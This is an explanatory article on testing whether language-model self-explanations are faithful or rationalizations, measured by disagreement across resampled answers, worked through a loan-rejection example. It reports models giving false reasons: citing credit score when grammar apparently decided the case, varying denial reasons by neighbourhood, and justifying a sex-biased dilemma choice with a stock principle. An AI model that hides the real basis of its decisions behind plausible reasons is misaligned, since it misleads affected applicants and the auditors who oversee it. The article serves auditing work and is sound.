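# Resampling disagreement as a test of whether AI explanations are rationalizations

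## Model explanations, rationalizations and repeated samples

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain why they gave an answer. Such an account is called a self-explanation, and most users never see any other kind. One proposed check on self-explanations requires only asking the same model the same question many times and comparing the reasons it gives. Researchers call each repeat a sample and the process resampling.

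Suppose a lender gives a model the same loan application ten times, and the model rejects the applicant every time. It gives debt relative to income as the main reason in six replies, a poor credit history in three, and a short time in the present job in one. Which of these reasons, if any, led to the rejection? Does the variation itself show that the stated reasons are not the real ones?

US law requires a creditor that turns an applicant down to give the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) set out what this involves in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Under the official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". This duty still stands, although the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and a 2026 rule changed other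 parts of the same regulation. It is meant partly to deter discrimination and partly to show applicants what to fix. If a notice wrongly names debt as the reason, an applicant may pay it down and be rejected again.

The ten rejections are invented, but *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found much the same pattern in human resources software. Four fairly old models judged whether machine-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each model judged each text 90 times. The yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the justifications agreed less often. When checking whether a review kept within 200 words, a judge might cite 185 words in one run and 192 in another for the same text, and the most common justification appeared in only about 19% of runs. When the judge had a specific phrase to look for, the same justification appeared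 in well over 90% of runs.

Shergadwala reads the shifting word counts as inventions to support a verdict. But the judge may instead make a rough estimate each time, such as 185 or 192, and answer yes because the estimate is below 200. The count would then be wrong but still be the real reason for the verdict.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. In the loan case, a reply might begin "The main concern is the applicant's", with a 60% chance that the next word is "debt", 30% for "credit" and 10% for "job". The rest of the explanation has to fit the chosen word, so a single early draw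 can change the whole paragraph. At those odds, ten samples will give, on average, six replies with "debt", three with "credit" and one with "job", as in the example.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. All ten explanations would then cite debt, even though the model still assigns credit history a 30% probability before the temperature is applied. Agreement at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce only one reason.

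The justifications from Shergadwala's judges varied even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this kind of variation mainly to server load, in a passage Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. A server handles requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and changes in batch size cause small numerical differences in the model's calculations. If those differences reverse the ranking of two nearly equally likely tokens, the outputs diverge from that point.

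How much recent models' answers vary between runs depends on the model and the question. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged the persuasiveness of arguments in three separate runs. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment all three times on 89.8% of items, and MiniMax-M2.5 on 58.5%. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare ten times each. The median model gave its most common response in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question, where random choice would give 20% or less. Both studies' figures measure the consistency of answers, but Shergadwala's word counts show that the reasons given for a consistent answer can vary considerably more.

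A model's stated reasons can also change when its decision does not, even without sampling noise. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in data about the neighbourhood. The models had to approve or deny each application and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial. When a model denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the one from a neighbourhood with more minority residents. This held even for Mistral-7B, whose decisions hardly differed between the two versions. The models used greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise, so the change in neighbourhood data must account for the change in reasons. Resampling would not have caught this effect because it keeps the input fixed.

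### Explanations before and after the answer

A model can give its answer before or after its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, call these orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict, terms that Camburu and colleagues coined in 2018. Reasoning text that comes before the answer is now usually called chain of thought.

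In the first order, the model has already written "reject" when it starts its explanation. The explanation is therefore post hoc and cannot have helped to produce the answer. It may still be accurate, just as a driver can correctly report afterwards why she braked. With a chain of thought, the model computes its answer from a text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning could affect the answer.

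Reasoning that a model writes before its answer need not influence that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) count reasoning as post hoc whenever the conclusion was already certain before the model wrote the reasoning, even if the reasoning appears first in the text. If "reject" had a probability near 100% from the moment the model read an application, three paragraphs of deliberation before the verdict would still be post hoc. Lanham and colleagues add that post hoc reasoning can be faithful and other reasoning can be unfaithful, so the order of the text does not establish whether the reasoning is faithful.

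Asking for an explanation can also alter the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models chose between risky options with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. The one-sentence explanation brought most of the conversational models closer to the choices of a perfectly rational economic agent, and the mathematical one often did worse than the short one. A lender who adds "explain your decision" to a prompt may therefore audit a slightly different decision from the one the model would have made without that request.

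### Faithfulness, plausibility and rationalization

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly reports what produced the answer. However, Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test removes the facts that the explanation cites and checks whether the model's score drops. Another keeps only those facts and checks whether the score stays about the same. If the applicant's debt and credit history would each be enough for a rejection, an explanation that cites only debt passes the second test but fails the first, because the credit history still leads to a rejection when the debt is removed.

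Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are highly plausible, meaning that they seem convincing to readers. Developers optimize models to write coherent and helpful text, which persuades people whether or not it is true of the model. The danger may be greater in credit, where *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that a fluent reason with no basis in the data is more persuasive than the correct one.

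A rationalization is an explanation that justifies an answer by reasons that did not produce it. (Herrewijnen and colleagues use the word more neutrally, for any justification that a model generates.) Its statements about the case can all be true. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives a lending example in which a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asks for $3,064. The model approved the request when it was written in flawless English. When the researchers kept the finances the same but filled the text with grammatical errors, the model rejected it and cited the credit score. The score was low, but it was just as low in the approved version. A single pair of outputs could differ by chance, so the example on its own does not prove that grammar decided the case. If it did, the model's explanation was a rationalization, even though the credit score it cited was accurate.

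Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate matter from whether the answer is right. Lanham and colleagues use a question about what percentage of Huhulians, an imaginary people, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. Suppose a model picks 7.2% because someone left the answer key in the prompt, and then writes out 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The explanation is unfaithful, even though the answer and the arithmetic are correct, because the multiplication had no part in the choice.

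The reverse case comes from the experiment itself. Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there. It calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, found that 6% was not among the options and chose 4.67%. That answer is wrong, but the reasoning is a largely faithful account of it, because it shows where the error came in and how it affected the later steps, except for the unexplained jump from 6% to 4.67%. An auditor who checks only whether answers are correct will miss the first case and may misjudge the second.

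### From agreement on answers to agreement on reasons

Comparing samples began as a way to get better answers. The usual method had been to have the model write one chain of thought with greedy decoding and accept its answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead drew 40 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.7 for Google's PaLM-540B, and took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the output's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1%, about the same as the unweighted vote.

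They reasoned that a hard problem has several sound routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. They therefore welcomed varied reasoning, because an answer reached by many routes deserves more trust. The loan case looks the same from outside, with three routes to one verdict. But when a sum has three valid derivations, it doesn't matter which one the model writes down. An applicant who wants to know why the model turned her down is asking about a cause, so three different replies are a problem for her.

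Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, measured agreement between explanations, whereas earlier work on uncertainty had dealt almost entirely with answers. They first asked InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how confident they were in their explanations, but the reported confidence was nearly always high, which made it useless as a measure. They then generated many explanations for each question and compared them step by step. In one version they paraphrased the question, and in the other they kept the wording fixed and relied on temperature for variation. Only the second is resampling in the strict sense. They reported that explanations with less variation tended to be more faithful, and any attempt to detect rationalizations by resampling depends on that link.

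Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, objected that such comparisons treat an explanation as unstructured text. They had models split a question into sub-questions and link the answers in a graph, so that two explanations could differ in structure as well as wording. They did this partly because several reasoning paths can reach the same answer, some with logical leaps. A path with a leap is a worse argument, but it could still be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

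Tanneru and colleagues took the idea of paraphrasing from an older family of methods that explain a classifier by probing it with near-copies of a case. The best known is LIME, published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016. LIME makes random variants of the case, collects the classifier's prediction for each, gives the closest variants the most weight and fits a simple linear formula, whose largest terms serve as the explanation. Because the variants are random, the explanation can change between runs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for the five most important features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, ran it ten times on a single applicant in real Italian loan data, and with badly chosen settings the explanations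 were totally different between runs. Instability is still the most frequent complaint about the method, according to *Green LIME* (2025), and researchers were still measuring it in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). In all these studies the classifier stays fixed and only the explainer varies, so the disagreement comes from LIME and is not evidence against the classifier. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, so a change of reason could come from either. Better settings gave Visani and colleagues stable explanations for their loan applicant, but they warned that an explanation can be the same on every run and still be far from what the model does.

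## How disagreement between samples is measured

An auditor comparing a model's reasons across runs has to decide what to rerun and how to score the disagreement between the resulting texts. Both decisions affect the score, so two studies can report different levels of disagreement for the same model and question.

### Four ways to draw the samples

In the simplest design, the model reads the loan application from the start each time and writes both a decision and an explanation. Tanneru and colleagues used this design, sampling five explanations per question at a temperature of 1, with a new answer each time. The explanations can then vary because the model changes its answer or because it keeps the answer and changes its reasons, and their score does not separate the two. If a model rejects an applicant in one run and approves her in the next, the explanations should differ, but the score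 counts the difference as inconsistency.

A second design holds the answer fixed so that only the reasons can vary. The auditor writes "reject" into the model's text and lets the model continue with an explanation, repeating this ten times. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) applies the same idea to SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a classifier's prediction. In one setup, the researchers kept the trained classifier fixed and varied only the background data that SHAP samples. In another, they retrained the classifier with different random seeds and kept the SHAP settings fixed.

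Fixing the answer matters only if the model usually reasons before it answers. If the model usually answers first, it is already explaining a fixed answer, so the auditor gets the same range of explanations as from the first design with the approvals set aside. If it usually reasons first, fixing the answer removes its chain of thought, and it writes a post hoc explanation instead. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) suggests comparing the two for the same choice. If a narrator given only the verdict can write explanations that are just as plausible and useful as the original reasoning, then plausibility and usefulness are not evidence that the original reasoning explains the decision.

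The third design tests sensitivity to phrasing by rewording the question. Tanneru and colleagues had InstructGPT write ten versions of each question, such as changing "How many peaches does Steven have?" to "What is the number of peaches Steven has?" They assumed that the model's true reasoning process stays the same across versions. But a model may treat two wordings differently, so a change in its stated reason could be accurate. Unless the temperature is zero, the results also include sampling noise.

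Measuring an effect against paraphrase noise instead of sampling noise can reverse the conclusion. *Compared to What?* (2026) made targeted changes to prompts and tested whether the output changed by more than chance. Fourteen effects were significant compared with the variation among ten samples from an unchanged prompt, but twelve of those were no longer significant compared with the variation between paraphrases. The way the paraphrase test was built also made it stricter, and the paper did not determine how much of the drop came from that.

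Neither source of variance always dominates. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in the ideas' originality and about 34% of the variance in their number.

The fourth design varies the temperature, which shows how strongly a model prefers its leading reason. With the earlier probabilities of 60% for debt, 30% for credit history and 10% for time in the job, two random replies name different reasons 54% of the time at a temperature of 1. The rate is 35% at 0.5, 63% at 2 and, in theory, 0% at zero. The model is the same in all four cases, so a disagreement score means little unless the temperature is reported too.

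### Counting pairs and computing entropy

Suppose the lender samples ten new replies. All ten reject the applicant, and this time five give debt as the main reason, three give credit history and two give the short time in the job.

One measure counts pairs. If n replies fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs whose members come from different groups:

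D = 1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Ten replies make 45 pairs. The debt group contains 10 matching pairs, the credit group 3 and the job group 1, so the other 31 pairs disagree and the pairwise disagreement, D, is 31/45, or 0.69. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the matching share, one minus D, to check whether a model translates a written requirement into the same logical formula on each of five attempts. Fleiss' framework for measuring agreement among several human raters also uses the matching share.

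The other common measure is entropy, which is zero when every reply falls into one group and grows as the replies spread more evenly over more groups. With pₖ as the share of replies in group k:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The loan shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, which total about 1.03 nats. This is close to the maximum for three reasons, ln 3 or about 1.10, which an even split would give. The answers have zero entropy because every reply is a rejection.

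Before using either formula, a person or program must decide which replies belong together. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automated this step for short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used a language model to judge whether the answers in each pair entailed each other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be too. They grouped answers that did. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.

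Semantic entropy is the entropy over those groups. Where the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of a meaning c for a question x is the sum over all the sampled texts s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the texts s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the meanings c

In practice, Farquhar and colleagues adjust each text's probability for its length, since longer texts are less probable because they contain more tokens. They then rescale the group probabilities to add up to one. When probabilities are unavailable, they use the share of samples in each group, as in the loan calculation. This discrete version performed about as well.

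Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, flagged wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Entropy computed over exact wordings reached 0.69, so grouping by meaning helped. The positive cases in that test were incorrect answers, not unfaithful explanations, and the method is not designed to catch errors that a model makes consistently.

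With reasons, the grouping is harder to settle than with capital cities. An auditor might merge debt and credit history as two aspects of "poor creditworthiness". A stricter one might divide the debt group into three replies about debt relative to income and two about the size of the monthly payments. The same ten replies then give quite different results:

| Grouping of the ten reasons | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) | Pairwise disagreement |
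| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt, credit history, job | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Debt merged with credit history | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Credit history merged with job | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Debt divided in two | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1.37 | 0.82 |

Merging two groups of explanations can halve the entropy even though the model's text hasn't changed. The grouping should depend on what the explanation is for. In a lending audit, there is good reason to separate explanations that cite debt from those that cite credit history, because a rejected applicant could address the first by paying down debt but would have to repair a credit history in some other way.

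### Separating answers from reasons

When the decisions vary as well as the reasons, a standard identity called the chain rule splits the total entropy into two parts:

H(answer, reason) = H(answer) + H(reason given answer)

The first term measures answer disagreement, which is how often samples reach different final answers. The second measures rationale disagreement, which is how often samples that share an answer give different reasons for it. The auditor computes the second term by taking the entropy of the reasons within each answer, then averaging these entropies weighted by how common each answer is. For the first applicant, the entire total of 1.03 nats is rationale disagreement.

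The model rejects a second applicant eight times and approves them twice. Four rejections cite debt, four cite credit history, and both approvals cite a steady income. The answer entropy is 0.50. The reasons for rejection split evenly, so their entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the reasons for approval do not vary, so their entropy is 0. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.55. The total is 1.05 nats, almost the same as for the first applicant, but nearly half of it comes from variation in the loan decision.

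Pairs of samples can be divided in the same way. For the second applicant, 16 of the 45 pairs differ in the decision and another 16 share the decision but not the reason, so the overall disagreement is 0.71. Reporting only the totals, 0.69 and 0.71, would make the two applicants look alike. But the second applicant might have been approved on another run, which is a more basic complaint than a changing explanation.

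### Comparing explanations that have several steps

So far each reply has had one main reason. Real explanations often run to several steps, and two of them can agree in part. Tanneru and colleagues therefore match steps. For two chains of thought a and b, with m and n steps, their agreement score is

A(a, b) = [Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(aᵢ, bⱼ)] / (m + n)

where E is 1 if two steps entail each other and 0 if they do not. Put simply, the score is the share of all the steps that have a partner in the other explanation.

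Suppose one explanation has three steps: the applicant's debt is 52% of her income, the limit is 40%, and so the application fails. Another has two: her credit score is 584, and so the application fails. Only the last step matches, and it counts once from each explanation, so the score is two out of five steps, or 0.4. The explanations share no reasons and score 0.4 only because both end with the verdict, so an auditor who wants to compare reasons should remove the verdict steps first.

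Tanneru and colleagues then average the agreement between each new sample and the original explanation. They call the result "uncertainty", but it rises when the explanations agree, so taking the name literally reverses the meaning of the results. Elsewhere in the paper they plot it as "explanation confidence", which fits better.

Comparing every sample with one original also makes the score depend on which explanation came first. In the loan case where each explanation gives a single reason, if the original cites debt, four of the other nine agree with it and the score is 0.44. If it cites credit history, the score is 0.22, and if it cites the job, 0.11. The average over all ten possible originals is 0.31, which is one minus the pairwise disagreement. Comparing all pairs removes this dependence with almost no extra compute, because most of the compute goes into generating the samples.

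For a second kind of explanation, the model lists the words in the question that mattered most. Tanneru and colleagues compared the top three words using token agreement, the share of words that appear in both lists, and token rank, the share that appear in the same position in both. If one run lists "debt, score, job" and another lists "score, debt, job", token agreement is 1 and token rank is 1/3. Their uncertainty formula uses token rank, so swapping the first two words makes a model look much less consistent.

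Da and colleagues compare the whole structure of their graphs, in which the nodes are answers and the edges are the sub-questions that join them. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other, over all the ways of matching their steps. Replacing one step with another adds a penalty of one minus the similarity of their meanings, as measured by an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Deleting a step adds a penalty of one minus its average similarity to the other steps in its own graph, so removing a redundant step adds little.

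This captures differences that a list of reasons would miss, such as a step that goes directly from income to rejection. But it compares the output of several special prompts, not the paragraph a lender would send to an applicant. Of the five models tested, Phi-4 and Llama3-8B were also the least stable at producing the graphs.

Da and colleagues define the final uncertainty score as the variance of the distances between explanations, so complete disagreement can score lower than partial disagreement. Suppose three explanations each lie at a distance of 6 from the other two. The distances are 6, 6 and 6, and their variance is zero, the same as for three identical explanations. If two are identical and the third lies at a distance of 6 from both, the distances are 0, 6 and 6, with a variance of 8. Including each explanation's zero distance to itself changes the two scores to 8 and about 8.9,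 still in the wrong order. The average distance, 6 in the first case and 4 in the second, would rank them correctly.

### Errors in deciding what counts as the same reason

The most obvious error is to treat a rewording as a new reason. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so their method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. It would also separate "high debt" from "debt at 52% of income".

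They used a looser rule for longer texts, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This fixes the date example but can create a new problem. A reply that cites both debt and credit history matches a reply that cites only debt and one that cites only credit history, even though those two don't match each other. Their grouping procedure saves time by comparing each new reply with only one member of each existing group, so under this rule the entropy can depend on the order of the replies, which should not matter. If the combined reply comes first, all three end up in one group and the entropy is zero. If the debt reply comes first, the credit reply ends up alone and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

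Other researchers use the name semantic entropy for a measure that uses a different grouping rule. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups responses whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75. This rule works across languages, but it might well group "her debt is too high" with "her debt is not too high" because the sentences are similar. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

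Disagreement is harder to measure when replies give incomplete lists of reasons. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and resampled individual sentences, the new sentence often covered a different subject, such as family one time and profession the next. This variation reflected uncertainty about which fact to mention next, not about the facts themselves. Likewise, a reply that cites debt and one that cites credit history may each give part of the same longer list.

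To solve this, they broke each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. Poorly aimed questions caused most of the errors. A lender could adapt the method by asking, in separate runs, whether each factor counted against the applicant. But the model may agree that debt counted against the applicant only because the question mentioned it.

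*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests a claim more directly. An entailment model labels each of 25 resampled replies as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy of the labels. The labels separate a reply that leaves out debt from one that calls the debt acceptable. The entropy loses this distinction, since 15 supporting replies give 0.67 nats whether the other 10 are silent or contradict the claim. If all 25 replies contradict the claim, the entropy is zero. An auditor therefore needs the three counts as well as the score.

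Finally, the model that compares the replies makes mistakes. Suppose ten replies all give the same reason, and the comparison model wrongly judges 5% of matching pairs to be different. If each later reply is compared once with the first, and the errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one reply is wrongly separated from the first. A single reply placed in its own group raises the entropy from zero to 0.33 nats. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers partly because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters, and anyone auditing explanations would need to run a similar check on their own material. A fixed list of reasons, such as the nine standard denial reasons that Agarwal and colleagues gave their models, removes the comparison step but misses any reason not on the list.

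### Variation from the server and from the request

Even a perfect comparison would pick up some variation not caused by random token choice. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times, and for some combinations they compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases a wider one. If token sampling caused most of the variation, the scores should have been closer together at zero.

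They suggest several possible causes, which they did not test separately: the way servers batch requests, other differences in infrastructure, the routing of tokens between parts of a model, and randomness built into the reasoning methods. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed would not remove the batching effect, because the seed controls only the sampling step and batching alters the probabilities before that step.

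ReasonBENCH measured task scores, not the content of explanations, so it doesn't estimate how often an explanation would change from "debt" to "credit history" at temperature zero. But it gives auditors a reason to run some samples at temperature zero and measure that background variation before attributing all disagreement between samples to the temperature.

Asking a model for an explanation can change how much its answers vary. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". Each model answered ten times with a bare number and ten times with a number and a short reason. Asking for a reason usually made a model's numbers vary less. For "very unlikely", the variance clearly fell in every model whose numbers had varied much. However, the models also moved further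 apart from one another.

Petridis and colleagues read the replies to find out why there were exceptions. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain its number for "impossible", it sometimes reasoned correctly towards zero, sometimes settled on 50, and at least once reversed the scale and answered 90. In several trials, the open model gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur instead of interpreting the expression. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent only on "possible", which people also read in two different ways. The extra variation there may reflect a real ambiguity that was hidden when the models gave only numbers.

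The prompt asked for the number first and the reason second. If a model does no hidden reasoning and keeps to that order, it writes the reason too late to affect the number, so the request alone must have caused the difference. But in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made much the same risky choices whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think kept their choices steady when asked for a one-sentence explanation but changed them when asked for a mathematical one.

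The chain rule requires answer entropy and reason entropy to be measured on the same runs. An auditor who measures answer entropy on decisions made without explanations, and reason entropy on decisions made with them, may be adding figures from two different distributions.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

The measures above are estimates without guarantees. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) uses conformal prediction to provide a guarantee for explanations that consist of important words from the question. The model gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and the method keeps every word that scores at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more words.

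The method chooses λ using a calibration set of n questions in which people have marked the words they consider essential. The loss on a question is the share of marked words that the method fails to keep. For a given risk level α, the method picks the smallest λ at which the average loss on the calibration set is no more than α − (1 − α)/n. With 100 questions and an α of 0.45, that limit is 0.4445. The expected loss on a new question is then at most α.

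The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. A lender that calibrated on last year's applicants and then entered a new market would break that assumption. Li and Huai also provide a version that tolerates a limited number of synonym substitutions in the question but produces a slightly larger set of words.

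Within those limits, the guarantee held in tests, but it is modest. On a set of medical cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash met the 0.45 target with an average loss of 0.44, so the kept words still missed, on average, 44% of what people had marked. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any one applicant. It also holds however poor the model's scores are, because the method can compensate by keeping more words.

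More importantly for an audit, the set is compared with human judgments about which words matter, so the loss measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a model rejected an applicant because of her neighbourhood, but loan officers had marked "debt" as the essential word, a set that contained "debt" and left out the neighbourhood would have a loss of zero. The guarantee also does not cover agreement between repeated samples, so a model could give a different set of words on every run and still satisfy it.

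## What disagreement can and cannot prove in principle

A high disagreement score shows that a model's explanations vary. We need a further argument to conclude that some of them are false, and that argument works best when the explanations contradict each other.

Suppose a model rejects an applicant, and an auditor asks it twice why. One reply attributes the rejection to the applicant's debt alone. The other attributes it to her credit history and adds that her debt made no difference. Both replies are about the same rejection, so at least one must be wrong about its cause, and the auditor can tell this without looking inside the model.

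The argument also gives a minimum number of false explanations. Suppose ten replies each name a sole reason for the same rejection. Five name debt, three name credit history, and two name the applicant's short time in the job. At most five can be true, so at least five are false. The argument does not identify which ones are false, and all ten are false if the applicant's neighbourhood decided the case.

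### When contradictory explanations can both be true

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, set out an early version of this argument and an important exception to it. In their example, a model answers two questions about one photograph, saying that it shows an animal "because there is a dog" and that it does not show a husky "because there is no dog". At least one explanation is unfaithful, or at least one decision is faulty. If the model recognised the dog when processing one question but missed it when processing the other, both explanations are faithful and a decision is faulty.

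They then searched for such contradictions in a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A second network worked backwards from a contradictory explanation to an input that might produce it. Starting from 9,824 test items, they found 540 distinct contradictory pairs and estimated that about 443 came from realistic inputs. In one pair, the model wrote both "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside". The model chose its answer from the explanation alone, so the explanations helped produce the answers. The contradictions are therefore better evidence of faulty decisions than of rationalization.

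When a model reasons before it answers, resampling can produce different explanations that are all accurate, because the verdict may depend on reasoning that differs between runs. One run may reject a loan applicant because of her debt and the next because of her credit history. She could still complain that chance determined the grounds for her rejection, but that complaint is about the decision process rather than the accuracy of the explanations.

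If the model gives its verdict before its explanation, with no hidden reasoning, the exception hardly applies, because the model computes the verdict from the application alone, in essentially the same way each time. Ten such rejections share a cause, so contradictory accounts of that cause cannot all be true.

An auditor can also fix the answer by writing "reject" into the model's text, but should do this only for applications that the model itself rejected. Otherwise, the explanation does not report a decision the model made. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) always asked the model to explain the answer suggested by a cue in the prompt, even on questions where the model had resisted the cue and chosen a different answer.

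Most explanations that differ across samples don't contradict each other, since each may give part of a longer list of reasons. They do conflict if each names a different main reason. An auditor who wants to use the contradiction argument should therefore ask a question whose different answers can't both be true, such as whether the model would have approved the same applicant with less debt.

### Four combinations of answers and reasons

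When a model is resampled, its answers can be stable or unstable, and so can the reasons it gives for any one answer. All four combinations can occur whether the explanations are faithful or unfaithful.

| Answer | Reasons | A faithful mechanism | An unfaithful mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | Debt causes the rejection, and the model always cites debt | The neighbourhood causes the rejection, and the model always cites debt |
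| Stable | Unstable | Debt and credit history are each enough for a rejection, and each reply gives one of them | The neighbourhood causes the rejection, and the model finds a new excuse each time |
| Unstable | Stable | The case is close: debt and a steady income pull in opposite directions, and the model cites whichever prevailed | Grammatical errors make a clear approval uncertain, and the model has one stock reason for each verdict |
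| Unstable | Unstable | The model is unsure, considers different facts in each run and follows them to a verdict | The verdict is close to a coin toss, and the model cites any fact that supports it |

The most serious case for an auditor is a stable hidden bias that the model always justifies in the same way, because resampling shows perfect agreement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example of such a justification. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the men die, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. If the model cited the same principle in every rerun of the original question, its explanation would look entirely reliable.

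When a model repeats its answer across runs but changes its reasons, the disagreement can be harmless if each of those reasons is sufficient for the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the question "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", with Tonga and France as the options. A model could choose France because Paris is its capital, or just because Paris is a city there. If it used the first reason in one run and the second in another, its explanations would differ but both would be accurate.

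Unstable answers often reflect honest uncertainty, and they limit how well even a perfect explanation can help predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues score a model's explanations by how much they help another model predict its answers to similar cases. A score of 100% means the explanations remove every prediction error, and 0% means they do not help. The researchers repeatedly sampled two models' answers and calculated the best score possible by always predicting the most likely answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation in the answers therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest could come from poor explanations or from predictors that used them poorly.

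### Disagreement as a likelihood ratio

Since every combination has an innocent cause, disagreement can only change the odds that an explanation is unfaithful. The size of the change is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(disagreement | unfaithful) / P(disagreement | faithful)

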